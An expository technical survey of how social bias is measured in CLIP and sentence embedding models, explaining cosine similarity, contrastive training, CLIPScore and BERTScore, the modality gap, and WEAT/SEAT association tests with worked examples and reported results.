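# Measuring social bias in sentence and image embedding models

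## Encoders, embeddings and the meanings of social bias

An encoder is a trained model that turns a text or an image into a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding. Software built on the encoder treats inputs with similar embeddings as alike, for example when matching captions to pictures or CVs to job adverts. Encoders learn from very large collections of text and pictures, much of it from the web, and they absorb the stereotypes and gaps in that material. Researchers who study social bias in embeddings want to know how much the resulting similarity scores depend on the gender, race or culture of the people shown or named.

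Qiu, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning*, collected photographs of people and wrote two captions for each that differed only in the gender word, such as "a woman who is reading" and "a man who is reading". They scored both captions against the picture with CLIPScore, a measure of caption quality based on CLIP, OpenAI's paired encoders for images and text. In one of their examples, the caption with the wrong gender scored 0.75 and the correct one scored 0.72. One picture could be a chance result, and how small a difference of 0.03 is depends on what the score measures.

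### The cosine

CLIPScore starts from cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom divides by the vectors' lengths, so only their directions affect the result. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

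Suppose an embedding had just two numbers, the first for how medical a scene looks and the second running from feminine (negative) to masculine (positive). A photo of a male doctor is at (4, 3) and a photo of a female doctor is at (4, −3), both of length 5. If the text "a doctor" is at (1, 0), its cosine with either photo is 4/5, or 0.8. If the text is instead at (4, 1), which leans slightly masculine, its cosine with the man's photo rises to 0.92 and its cosine with the woman's falls to 0.63, although neither photo has moved. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and no single one matches a concept as clear as "medical", but a text's embedding can still lean toward one gender in the same way.

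*CLIPScore* (2021), which introduced the metric, multiplies the cosine by 2.5 to get the score. The scores of 0.75 and 0.72 therefore correspond to cosines of 0.300 and 0.288, or angles of roughly 72.5 and 73.3 degrees, so the wrong caption ranked higher by less than one degree.

### How contrastive training places the embeddings

CLIP's encoders learned these angles from 400 million image-caption pairs gathered from the web, by a method called contrastive training. At each step the encoders process a batch of $N$ pairs, which gives $N^2$ possible matches between an image and a caption. *Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained Models are Zero-Shot Human Scanpath Predictors* (2023) describes the aim of training as maximising the cosine for the $N$ correct pairs and minimising it for the $N^2-N$ incorrect ones.

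The loss, the quantity that training drives down, works like a multiple-choice test. Write $s_{ik}$ for the cosine between picture $i$ and caption $k$. Picture $i$ contributes

$$-\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}$$

The fraction is the share of the total weight that falls on the true caption. If the true caption has all the weight, the loss is zero. The full loss averages this over all the pictures, does the same for matching each caption against the pictures, and takes the mean of the two averages. Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) call this full loss symmetric InfoNCE in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*.

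The symbol $\tau$ is the temperature, a positive number that CLIP learns along with its other parameters. The lower it is, the more a small gap in cosine matters. If a picture in a batch of two has cosine 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 with the other, the true caption gets 88% of the weight at a temperature of 0.05 and more than 99.99% at 0.01. At the lower temperature, even the 0.012 gap between the two captions above gives odds of about 3.3 to 1 in favour of the wrong one.

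This loss does not refer to gender or race. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, point out that the encoders never see demographic labels in training, and conclude that any social signal must enter through the text. This is nearly right, but the signal can also come from pairing images with captions that don't mention gender, as when pictures of women repeatedly appear with the word "nurse".

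Sentence encoders learn in much the same way from pairs of texts. Sentence-BERT, a well-known family of such encoders, is trained on pairs such as questions and answers from the Stack Exchange forums, and its model all-mpnet-base-v2 was trained on more than a billion pairs (*Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy for self-supervised training*, 2025). Mismatched pairs don't have to be collected separately, because any query in a batch can be paired with another query's document, as the survey *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025) explains. The batch loss in *GRACE* (2025) has the same form as CLIP's, except that it runs only from query to document.

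Recent text encoders use the same principle but differ in the details. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) uses contrastive losses in all three training stages, but only the first draws mismatched texts from the batch. The later stages use fixed groups of eight candidates, which for retrieval include "hard" negatives picked from a set range of the search ranking.

### Why co-occurrence becomes closeness

Consider the best possible guesser at the multiple-choice test. It sees a picture $x$ and a list of captions, one of them the true partner and the rest drawn at random. It should weight each caption $y$ by $p(y\mid x)/p(y)$, which is how much more often $y$ turns up with $x$ than it turns up in general. The loss weights each caption by $e^{s/\tau}$. The loss is lowest when the two sets of weights agree, and taking logarithms gives

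$$\frac{s(x,y)}{\tau}=\ln\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}+\text{constant}$$

The logarithm on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of $x$ and $y$. It is zero when the two appear together exactly as often as expected by chance, and positive when they appear together more often. Uesaka and colleagues restate the result as a proposition that the ideal similarity under CLIP's loss is PMI plus a constant.

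Suppose, for illustration, that half the pictures in a training set show women and half show men, and that 80 of every 100 captions with the word "nurse" go with pictures of women. The ratio inside the logarithm is then 1.6 for women and 0.4 for men, so the two PMIs differ by ln 4, about 1.39. At a temperature of 0.01, an ideal encoder would give "nurse" a cosine 0.014 higher with pictures of women than with pictures of men. This calculation treats all pictures of women as one item, which no real encoder does. A four-to-one imbalance in the data would produce a gap about as large as the one that put the wrong caption ahead.

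Uesaka and colleagues give two reasons why real encoders may miss the ideal. The optimisation can settle short of the best solution, and a cosine between two single points may be too simple to reproduce every PMI value. *A Probabilistic Model Behind Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) argues that encoders need not learn PMI at all. Cosines must lie between −1 and 1, so training does best by pushing the cosines of matching items towards 1 and those of dissimilar items towards −1. That objection seems strongest where the matching items are altered copies of the same data. But a caption such as "a photo of dogs" fits many pictures, so Uesaka and colleagues doubt that perfect alignment between images and text is practical.

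So the formula is best read as predicting only the direction of the effect, with things that appear together in the data ending up closer than things that do not. There is good experimental support for this. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, computed the PMI of word pairs in the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-caption pairs. They then generated 200,000 pictures, each showing a target object beside another object, and had a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M name the target. Accuracy rose with the PMI of the pair (r = 0.97) and was 14 percentage points higher for the top 5% of PMI values than for the bottom 5%. PMI already adjusts for how common each word is, so the rarity of individual objects cannot explain this.

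In a further test, they pasted a small picture of another object into ordinary photographs. Accuracy again correlated with PMI, though less strongly (r = 0.75), and objects that rarely appear with the target in the captions lowered accuracy by up to 10 points. This result is more telling because the experimenters chose which objects appeared together.

Those pairs are mostly about objects such as brooms. For people, *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024) examined LAION-400M captions that contain both an occupation or trait word and a gendered pronoun, along with a sample of the matching pictures that show faces. Captions with "nurse" mostly accompanied pictures of people whom viewers would conventionally read as female. The makers of LAION-400M had also filtered the web data, dropping every pair whose CLIP cosine fell below 0.3. That rule would remove the correct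 caption in the opening example (0.288) and keep the wrong one (0.300).

### Two meanings of bias

"Bias" covers two different things in this literature, and Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, define them separately.

One meaning of social bias is stereotyped association, in which the embeddings of one group lie closer than another's to some idea, such as "criminal" or "nurse". Ramos and colleagues call this bias as spurious correlation. In *Bias Begets Bias* (2024), pictures of male medical staff scored on average 0.02 higher than pictures of female staff against the prompt "doctor", and 0.061 lower against "nurse". Ramos and colleagues also cite an earlier finding by Birhane and colleagues that CLIP matched images of female astronauts more closely with "a smiling housewife" than with "an astronaut". Most nurses are in fact women, so whether an encoder that reflects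 this is biased depends on the standard used to judge it, which the word "spurious" takes for granted.

The other kind of bias is unequal performance, where the encoder works less well for some people. Ramos and colleagues measure it with recall, which is the share of pictures of each group for which the correct caption is among the top five that the encoder retrieves. An encoder could do this for 90 in 100 pictures of lighter-skinned people and 75 in 100 of darker-skinned people without associating either group with anything unpleasant. It could also find the right caption every time for everyone and still place one group nearer to "criminal". A test for one kind of bias can therefore miss the other. The two sometimes occur together. If an association between men and some activity ranks the wrong caption above the right one, and this happens mostly with pictures of women, the scores are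 also less accurate for women.

Intrinsic bias is bias in the embeddings, such as a difference in average cosine between "doctor" and pictures of men or women. Downstream bias is bias in the results of a task that uses the embeddings, such as the share of women among the first twenty pictures that a search for "doctor" returns. The size of one does not determine the size of the other. A cosine gap of 0.02 may change nothing when the pictures' cosines with the query are 0.1 apart, but it may reorder the whole page when they are nearly tied.

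Ramos and colleagues use "downstream" more narrowly, for models whose embedding space has changed through further training. Under the wider definition, the results of a search tool that ranks photos by cosine similarity between embeddings from an unmodified CLIP model also count as downstream. This difference is easy to overlook when comparing papers on bias transfer, the effect of bias in a pretrained model on bias in the systems built from it.

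### Perceived and self-identified groups

All these measurements require someone to decide who belongs to which group. In text, the label usually comes from a name, a pronoun or a word like "woman", while in images it is usually a guess by someone who doesn't know the person shown.

FairFace is a widely used test set of 108,501 face images. To label it, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) had three crowd workers judge the race, gender and age group of each face, and accepted any answer that two of them shared. If all three differed, three more workers judged the face, and the image was discarded if they could not agree either. Kärkkäinen and Joo then trained a model on these labels and rechecked by hand the cases where it disagreed. The labels therefore record perceived race and perceived gender. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) writes "black-annotated" instead of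 "Black" as a reminder of this. Al Sahili and colleagues mistakenly describe the FairFace race categories as "self-identified".

Observers often disagree about race. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender and race or ethnicity of people in nearly 200 million image regions, and checked a sample of 648 images against two human annotators. On race and ethnicity, the classifier's agreement with the humans was 0.638 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two humans agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.654. On gender, the classifier and the humans never confused male with female, but they differed over which images were too unclear to label. The method is also somewhat circular, because the classifiers are fine-tuned versions of SigLIP, another paired image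 and text encoder.

Perceived labels suit studies of how an encoder treats people who look a certain way, because the encoder receives only pixels. They are a poor guide to whether it works less well for people who belong to a particular group. For that question, *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) introduced FHIBE, a dataset of 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, who reported their own pronouns and ancestry. FHIBE is far smaller than the scraped collections, and the images alone cost nearly $308,500.

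With those labels, they found that CLIP described people with "he" pronouns in gender-neutral terms at a rate of 0.69 and people with "she" pronouns at 0.38, as if a man were the default person. CLIP also often misgendered people whose hairstyle did not fit the stereotype, such as long-haired people who use "he". A crowd worker might well make the same mistake, and a test that used the worker's label would then count CLIP's error as correct.

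## How cosine similarity compares captions, prompts and images

Most of the scores described so far compare an image with a text. Cosine similarity can also compare two texts, two images, or a change in a text with a change in an image. A value that is high for one kind of comparison can be ordinary for another.

### Text with text

The simplest way to compare two sentences is to give each a single embedding and take the cosine between them. *KG-FairDiff* (2026) does this in a system that rewrites prompts for image generators so that the pictures show a wider range of people. The system accepts a rewritten prompt only if its cosine with the user's original is at least 0.80, a cut-off its developers chose by trying four values on 20 prompts. After five failed attempts, however, the published algorithm returns the last rewrite.

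A single cosine gives no hint of which words made two sentences differ. BERTScore works word by word instead. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, split a candidate sentence and a human-written reference into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words, gives each token an embedding that also depends on the rest of the sentence. BERTScore then pairs every token with the most similar token in the other sentence. If the $m$ tokens of the reference have embeddings $u_1,\dots,u_m$ and the $n$ tokens of the candidate have embeddings $w_1,\dots,w_n$, then

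$$R=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j}\cos(u_i,w_j),\qquad P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{i}\cos(u_i,w_j),\qquad F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Recall, $R$, is the average best match for the reference's tokens, and precision, $P$, is the same for the candidate's tokens. $F$ combines the two.

Suppose the reference is "she is a doctor" and the candidate is "he is a doctor". If "she" and "he" have a cosine of 0.90 and the other three words match at 0.99, then $R$, $P$ and $F$ are all about 0.97, so the wrong pronoun lowers the scores very little. Users can give rarer words more weight, but because pronouns are common, this would normally reduce the penalty even further.

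Raw BERTScores fall in a narrow range, so Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaled version, $(R-b)/(1-b)$, where $b$ is the average score of a million randomly paired sentences. With a baseline of 0.85, the 0.97 above becomes 0.78. The candidates keep the same order, but the pronoun now seems to lower the score by 0.22 instead of 0.03.

BERTScore often agrees well with human ratings. When Zhang and colleagues compared the average scores of translation systems with human ratings, the correlation was 0.999 for German into English but only 0.499 for Turkish into English, though the Turkish figure is based on five systems. BERTScore is still used, for example in *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026), which covers machine-written descriptions of traffic scenes.

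Word frequency is known to distort cosine similarity. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found that cosines between BERT embeddings understate the similarity of common words relative to human judgements, even after controlling for words with several meanings. If the words for one group are much more common than those for another, their scores could therefore differ for reasons unrelated to stereotypes.

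### Pictures with captions and prompts

For a caption embedding $c$ and an image embedding $v$, the full formula for CLIPScore is

$$\text{CLIPScore}(c,v)=2.5\times\max(\cos(c,v),0)$$

The recommended version puts "A photo depicts" before every caption. *CLIPScore* reports cosines from about 0 to 0.4, which the factor of 2.5 stretches to roughly 0 to 1. A cosine above 0.4 would give a score above 1. The floor at zero is a precaution, since the tests produced no negative cosines. The factor suits the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, and *CLIPScore* warns that other versions may have a different spread of cosines.

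The same formula can score a generated picture against its prompt. If human captions are available, a variant called RefCLIPScore takes the harmonic mean of CLIPScore and the candidate caption's highest cosine similarity with any of them.

CLIPScore is good at judging literal descriptions. Its rank correlation with one set of expert ratings was 0.512, compared with 0.449 for SPICE, an older metric that needs human-written reference captions. It also scored the true caption higher than one with a wrong noun in 87% of pairs.

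CLIPScore does much worse when a good caption contains facts that the picture can't show. For news photographs, its scores matched people's choice between two captions 65% of the time, compared with 93% for METEOR, an older metric based on word matching. People also found captions with personality more engaging than plain descriptions in 65% of comparisons, but CLIPScore ranked the plain description higher in 80%. A high score is therefore evidence that a caption literally describes the image, but the score can also depend on who is in the picture, because CLIPScore inherits the biases of CLIP's training data.

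### Pictures with pictures, and changes with changes

Comparing two pictures requires only the image encoder and the cosine between their embeddings. CLIP's loss compares pictures only with captions, so training affects the cosine between two pictures indirectly, by placing pictures that fit the same captions close together. An association that CLIP learned from captions can therefore affect a comparison that involves no text.

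Directional similarity compares the change between two images with the change between two texts. *StyleGAN-NADA* (Gal, Patashnik and colleagues, 2021) retrains an image generator using only a text description, for instance to make a generator of dogs produce cats. Maximising the plain cosine between the CLIP embeddings of each picture and the target text worked badly, because the generator could raise the score with small pixel changes that did not make the picture match the text better. The score also did not penalise the generator for producing the same picture every time.

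They therefore took the difference between two text embeddings and the difference between two image embeddings, and compared those:

$$\Delta T=E_T(\text{target})-E_T(\text{source}),\qquad \Delta I=E_I(\text{new})-E_I(\text{old})$$

$$\text{directional similarity}=\frac{\Delta I\cdot\Delta T}{\lVert\Delta I\rVert\,\lVert\Delta T\rVert}$$

Here $E_T$ and $E_I$ are CLIP's text and image encoders. In the two-number example from the first section, the photo of a male doctor is at (4, 3) and the photo of a female doctor is at (4, −3), so the change is (0, −6). If "a male doctor" is at (5, 1) and "a female doctor" is at (5, −1), the text changes by (0, −2). The two changes point the same way, so the directional similarity is 1. The plain cosine between the second photo and the second text is only 0.90. Subtraction removes the medical content that both photos share.

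*A Survey on Generative Modeling with Limited Data* (2023) points out that the method assumes matching changes in text and images point in the same direction in CLIP's space. The survey also describes a version that replaces the text change with the difference between one target image and the average of the generator's images. Both versions are unreliable when the image barely changes, because the formula uses the direction of the change but not its size. The method can also pass on a stereotype. If the change from "a doctor" to "a nurse" includes a shift towards "feminine", an edit that turns a male doctor into a female nurse may score higher than one that changes only the uniform.

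### From scores to rankings and labels

A search tool ranks items by their cosine similarity to the query and keeps the top few. KG-FairDiff, for example, retrieves the five closest entries from a store of about 1,200 facts about stereotypes and cultures. Because only the order matters, multiplying every cosine by 2.5 doesn't change the results. But a small difference in cosine linked to a group can change which of several nearly tied items ranks first.

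Labelling works differently. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the paper that introduced CLIP, use the encoders for zero-shot labelling, meaning without any further training on the task. They turn each possible label into a text such as "a photo of a dog" and take its cosine with the picture. They then convert the cosines into probabilities with the same kind of fraction as in the training loss, where the scale $s$ is 1 divided by the temperature:

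$$p_k=\frac{e^{s\cos_k}}{\sum_j e^{s\cos_j}}$$

Suppose an image has a cosine similarity of 0.26 with "doctor" and 0.24 with "nurse". CLIP multiplies these by a scale of about 100, which gives 26 and 24. The softmax then gives "doctor" a probability of $e^{26}/(e^{26}+e^{24})$, or about 0.88, and "nurse" about 0.12.

If a similar picture of a woman has a cosine with "doctor" that is 0.02 lower, the two labels tie with a probability of 0.50 each. *Bias Begets Bias* found an average gap of about this size between pictures of male and female medical staff. If the woman's picture also has a slightly higher cosine with "nurse", the label changes to "nurse". Every 0.01 difference in cosine multiplies the odds between two labels by about 2.7.

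The scale affects how confident the result looks, but not which label gets the highest probability. Radford and colleagues started training at a temperature of 0.07, a scale of about 14, and capped the scale at 100 to keep training stable. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives CLIP's final temperature as 1/100, so the scale ended at its cap. At the starting scale, the doctor and nurse cosines would have given probabilities of 0.57 and 0.43.

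Models trained at lower temperatures also have smaller gaps between the cosines of correct and incorrect pairs. *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-shot Transfer in CLIP* (2023) found this when comparing models trained at 0.07 and 0.01. A gap of 0.02 is therefore not necessarily negligible, even though cosines can range from −1 to 1.

The 0.88 is the share "doctor" gets among the listed labels, not the chance that the person is a doctor. The shares add up to 1 even if none of the labels fits. If someone adds "surgeon" to the list and it also has a cosine of 0.26, "doctor" drops to 0.47 although the picture is the same.

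The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy. On ImageNet, a large test of object recognition, Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points by writing "a photo of a" before the label, and another 3.5 by averaging the embeddings of 80 different phrasings. A label on its own works less well partly because it can be ambiguous, as with "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine.

### The narrow cone and the modality gap

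Embeddings are not spread out like randomly chosen directions, which in a space of 512 dimensions usually have a cosine within 0.1 of zero. A cosine of 0 between two embeddings therefore does not necessarily mean they are unrelated, and a cosine of 0.5 does not necessarily mean they are fairly similar.

Liang and colleagues computed the cosine for every pair of photographs in a set of 5,000 and for every pair of their captions. With CLIP's encoders, the average was 0.47 for photographs and 0.51 for captions, and even the lowest values were slightly above zero. For ResNet, an image model trained without captions, the average was 0.56. The embeddings all lie in a narrow cone, so most pairs have a fairly high cosine whatever their content.

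Liang and colleagues found the cone even in models with random weights, including when the inputs were random noise. The uneven frequencies of words in training data, which earlier researchers had blamed, therefore can't be the whole explanation. In an untrained ResNet, the average cosine similarity was 0.99. Liang and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, a typical network layer with random weights is very likely to bring two vectors closer together, so the effect builds up with depth.

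Pictures and texts also occupy separate regions of CLIP's space, which Liang and colleagues named the modality gap. The centres of the two regions are 0.82 apart. This distance and the averages above imply a typical cosine between a photograph and an unrelated caption. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance between the centres is the average photo–photo cosine plus the average caption–caption cosine, minus twice the average photo–caption cosine. If all the figures describe the same embeddings, then

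$$0.82^2\approx 0.47+0.51-2c,\qquad c\approx 0.15$$

A cosine of 0.30 is high for a photograph and a caption but low for two photographs. In a text search of a collection containing both captions and photographs, unrelated captions would tend to rank above well-matched photographs.

Researchers disagree about the cause of the gap. Liang and colleagues argue that the two encoders start in different cones and that training keeps them apart. When they removed the gap before training a small model, the gap grew back to about 0.75, compared with 1.30 in a model that started normally. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) found a gap even in an idealised experiment without the proposed causes, which suggests that contrastive training itself creates it. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes, including too little training and captions that carry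 different information from their images. It also notes that narrowing the gap after training can make a model perform worse.

The gap between the picture and text regions can affect how a model labels people. Liang and colleagues had CLIP label the FairFace pictures from a list that included "criminal" and "gorilla", then widened the gap from 0.82 to 0.97. The share of faces given a crime-related or non-human label fell for all seven race categories, for example from 15.7% to 13.7% for white faces and from 6.3% to 5.2% for Middle Eastern faces. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Non-human labels became more common when the gap was too wide, and crime-related labels became more common when it was too narrow. Some of these labels therefore depended on the size of the gap, which has no obvious connection with the people shown.

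Cosine similarities from different models also aren't directly comparable. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) reports final logit scales from 57 to 92 for CLIP models with different encoder sizes and training data. A gap of 0.02 in similarity between two labels gives the higher-scoring label a probability of 0.76 at the lowest scale and 0.86 at the highest. A cut-off such as KG-FairDiff's 0.80 therefore has to be chosen again for each encoder, and a bias of 0.02 in one model isn't necessarily the same size as a bias of 0.02 in another.

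### The argument that cosines can be arbitrary

Comparing embeddings by cosine similarity assumes that training determines the angles between them. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that in some models it does not. They studied recommender models, which give every user and every item an embedding. The model predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their embeddings, which is cosine similarity without the division by the embeddings' lengths.

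If two films are at (1, 1) and (1, −1) and a user is at (2, 1), the predictions, which are the dot products of the user with each film, are 3 and 1, and the cosine between the films is 0. Multiplying the first number of every film by 3 and dividing the first number of every user by 3 moves the films to (3, 1) and (3, −1) and the user to (2/3, 1). The predictions are still 3 and 1, but the cosine between the films is now 0.8. Rescaling the second number in the same way instead would make it −0.8. If training depends only on the predictions, the data give no reason to prefer one of these cosines over the others.

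Whether training allows this rescaling depends on its regularisation, a penalty that discourages large numbers. If the penalty applies only to the product of the two sets of embeddings, rescaling doesn't change it. In the extreme case, one permitted rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly 0. If the penalty applies to users and items separately, rescaling changes it and the cosines are unique, although Steck and colleagues stress that unique values needn't be the most useful ones. In their simulation of 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters, three permitted rescalings of the same trained model gave very different similarities between items.

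The proof covers linear models trained on dot products. Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, but they did not show this.

Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the problem disappears if training itself uses vectors of length 1. CLIP meets this condition because Radford and colleagues normalise both embeddings before computing the loss. The disagreement is smaller than it looks from the titles, because Steck and colleagues had already proposed training on cosines as a remedy.

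Bouhsine's proof has a gap, however. Scaled to length 1, the two films are at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Multiplying each film's first number by 1.22 and its second by 0.71 keeps both lengths at 1 but raises their cosine from 0 to 0.5. With thousands of items pointing in varied directions, no rescaling of this kind could keep every length at 1, so the conclusion should still hold for a model like CLIP.

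*PACE* (2026) offers some experimental support for distinguishing training on dot products from training on cosines. An embedding's direction largely predicted its length after training on dot products, but was a poor predictor of it after training on cosines. *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) explains that ignoring length, as cosine does, assumes that length carries no useful information.

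Bouhsine accepts that the warning applies when vectors are normalised only after training. BERTScore does this with BERT's embeddings, so the warning is a bigger concern for BERTScore than for CLIPScore. BERTScore's agreement with human ratings suggests that its cosines are meaningful, but it does not rule out distortions like the one for common words.

Fixing the angles between embeddings also doesn't guarantee that they represent meaning correctly. Bouhsine says that the cosines of sentence encoders trained in this way "reflect genuine semantic relationships", but the proof doesn't establish this. An encoder can have well-defined angles and still place "nurse" closer to women than to men. Cosine also may not be the best way to compare embeddings. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Xinbo Ai, 2026) proposes a measure that counts two vectors as perfectly similar when their entries rank in the same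 order by size, even if the vectors are not parallel. Across 11 embedding models, this measure matched human ratings of sentence similarity better than cosine did.

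## Association tests for sentence encoders

Association tests measure whether the embeddings of one group of words are closer than those of another group to a set of attributes, such as pleasant words, and how consistently the members of each group follow the pattern. They compare groups because a single cosine, such as the one between a name and the word "pleasant", is hard to interpret.

### From reaction times to cosines

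These tests are based on the implicit association test (IAT), a psychology experiment in which people sort words by pressing one of two keys. In one round, people press one key for flowers and pleasant words and the other for insects and unpleasant words. In another round, flowers share a key with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant words. Most people are faster in the first round, and psychologists treat the difference in speed as a measure of how strongly people associate flowers with pleasantness.

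Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted the Implicit Association Test into the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which uses cosine similarity in place of reaction time. They applied it to GloVe, a set of word embeddings that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it in text.

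WEAT needs four lists of words. Two are targets, $X$ and $Y$, such as flowers and insects. The other two are attributes, $A$ and $B$, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. Each target word $w$ gets a score:

$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

A positive score means that the word is closer to the pleasant words. The test statistic adds up these scores, written $s(w)$ for short, in each target list and takes the difference:

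$$S=\sum_{x\in X}s(x)-\sum_{y\in Y}s(y)$$

A permutation test then estimates how easily chance could produce such a difference. It pools the target words, divides them into two equal groups in every possible way, and recomputes $S$ each time. The p-value is the share of these splits whose statistic, $S_i$, is at least as large as the real one:

$$p=\Pr\left[S_i\ge S\right]$$

The effect size $d$ divides the difference between the two groups' mean scores, $\bar{s}_X$ and $\bar{s}_Y$, by the standard deviation of all the target words' scores:

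$$d=\frac{\bar{s}_X-\bar{s}_Y}{\operatorname{sd}(s)}$$

Suppose the two words in $X$ score 0.06 and 0.04, and the two in $Y$ score 0.01 and −0.01. The group means are 0.05 and 0, so they differ by 0.05. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.027, which makes $d$ about 1.86. (This is the population standard deviation, which divides by four. Dividing by three, as for a sample, gives 1.61.)

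If every score were ten times smaller, the means would differ by only 0.005, but $d$ would still be 1.86, because it measures the gap between the two groups relative to the spread of the scores. Search engines and zero-shot labellers depend on the actual cosines, so $d$ can be large even when the gap is too small to change their results. Adding 0.1 to every score also leaves $d$ the same, so a positive $d$ doesn't show that the $Y$ words are closer to the unpleasant words than to the pleasant ones. Both groups may be closer to the pleasant words, with the $Y$ words less so.

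Researchers usually call a $d$ of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Those labels come from Cohen's $d$, which divides the difference between the group means by the spread within each group and has no upper limit. In the example, Cohen's $d$ would be 5. WEAT divides by the spread of both groups together, which includes the gap between them. With groups of equal size and the population standard deviation, its $d$ therefore cannot exceed 2.

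Even at 1.86, the example can't be statistically significant. There are six ways to split four words into two pairs, and the real split always counts as one of them, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/6, or about 0.17. With three words per group, there are 20 splits and the minimum p-value is exactly 0.05. With eight per group, the size of many of the original lists, there are 12,870 splits and the minimum is below 0.0001.

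Caliskan and colleagues reproduced every IAT finding they tried. For flowers and insects, $d$ was 1.50, compared with 1.35 in an experiment with 32 people. European American names were closer than African American names to pleasant words ($d$ = 1.41), and male names were closer than female names to career words as opposed to family words ($d$ = 1.81). The human effect size for career and family was 0.72. WEAT treats words as its subjects, so its $d$ depends on variation among words rather than among people, and the larger value doesn't mean that GloVe is more biased than people.

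They also found a correlation of 0.90 between the gender associations of 50 occupation words and the share of women in those jobs in the United States in 2015. An association test can therefore detect a fact about employment as easily as a prejudice, and $d$ alone can't distinguish the two.

### Putting the words into sentences

A sentence encoder can take a single word as input, but people normally use it on longer texts. May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, introduced the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which puts each word into sentence templates with almost no meaning of their own. "Katie" becomes "This is Katie.", "Katie is here." and "Katie is a person.", and "love" becomes "There is love." The encoder produces an embedding for each sentence, and SEAT applies the WEAT formulas to these embeddings in place of word embeddings.

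May and colleagues also changed how the permutation test handles ties. The original formula counts only splits that score higher than the real one, so it would have given the four-word example a p-value of 0. According to the appendix of *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, Caliskan and colleagues avoided this in practice by fitting a normal curve to the scores from a sample of splits. The scores in the new tests did not always follow a normal curve, so May and colleagues counted splits directly and included ties.

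With whole sentences, researchers could test stereotypes that single words can't express well. One test compared names common among Black women, such as Keisha, with names common among white women, such as Emily. Its attributes were words from the "angry Black woman" stereotype, such as "loud" and "hostile", and their opposites. Another pair of tests covered a double bind that psychologists had described for women in jobs seen as male. When a woman's success is clear, people tend to find her less likeable than a man in the same position, and when it is unclear, they tend to find her less competent. The tests used sentences like "Amy is an engineer with superior technical skills" for clear success and "Amy is an engineer" for unclear success.

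May and colleagues tested seven encoders. The simplest averaged a sentence's GloVe vectors, and the most recent was BERT. Some of the effect sizes for sentences are below, with an asterisk marking results significant at the 0.01 level after correction for multiple tests.

| Encoder | Flowers/insects, pleasant/unpleasant | European/African American names, pleasant/unpleasant | Male/female names, career/family | "Angry Black woman" stereotype | Double bind, competence ("is an engineer") |
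|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe average | 1.56* | 0.52* | 1.74* | 0.62* | 0.84 |
| InferSent | 1.65* | 1.07* | 1.69* | 0.98* | 1.42 |
| GenSen | 1.22* | 0.97* | 1.63* | 1.05* | 1.03 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 1.38* | 0.32 | 0.83* | −0.19 | 0.71 |
| ELMo | 0.42* | −0.38 | −0.38 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| GPT | 0.81* | 0.19 | 0.35 | −0.07 | 0.71 |
| BERT | 0.62* | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.17 | 1.17 |

The older encoders at the top show most of the stereotypes, and the newer ones at the bottom show few. But significance depends heavily on the number of items. BERT's 1.17 for the double bind is not significant after correction, because that test has only eight names per group. The GloVe average's 0.52 for European and African American names is significant, because each name appears in eight sentences. Those eight sentences are not independent evidence because they contain the same name, so the p-values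 for sentences are probably too low.

The templates also change the effect size. For the GloVe average, the same race test gave 1.41 with single words and 0.52 with sentences, although the vectors for the names were identical. The effect size probably fell because the template words "This is" and "is here" add variation, which increases the standard deviation in $d$.

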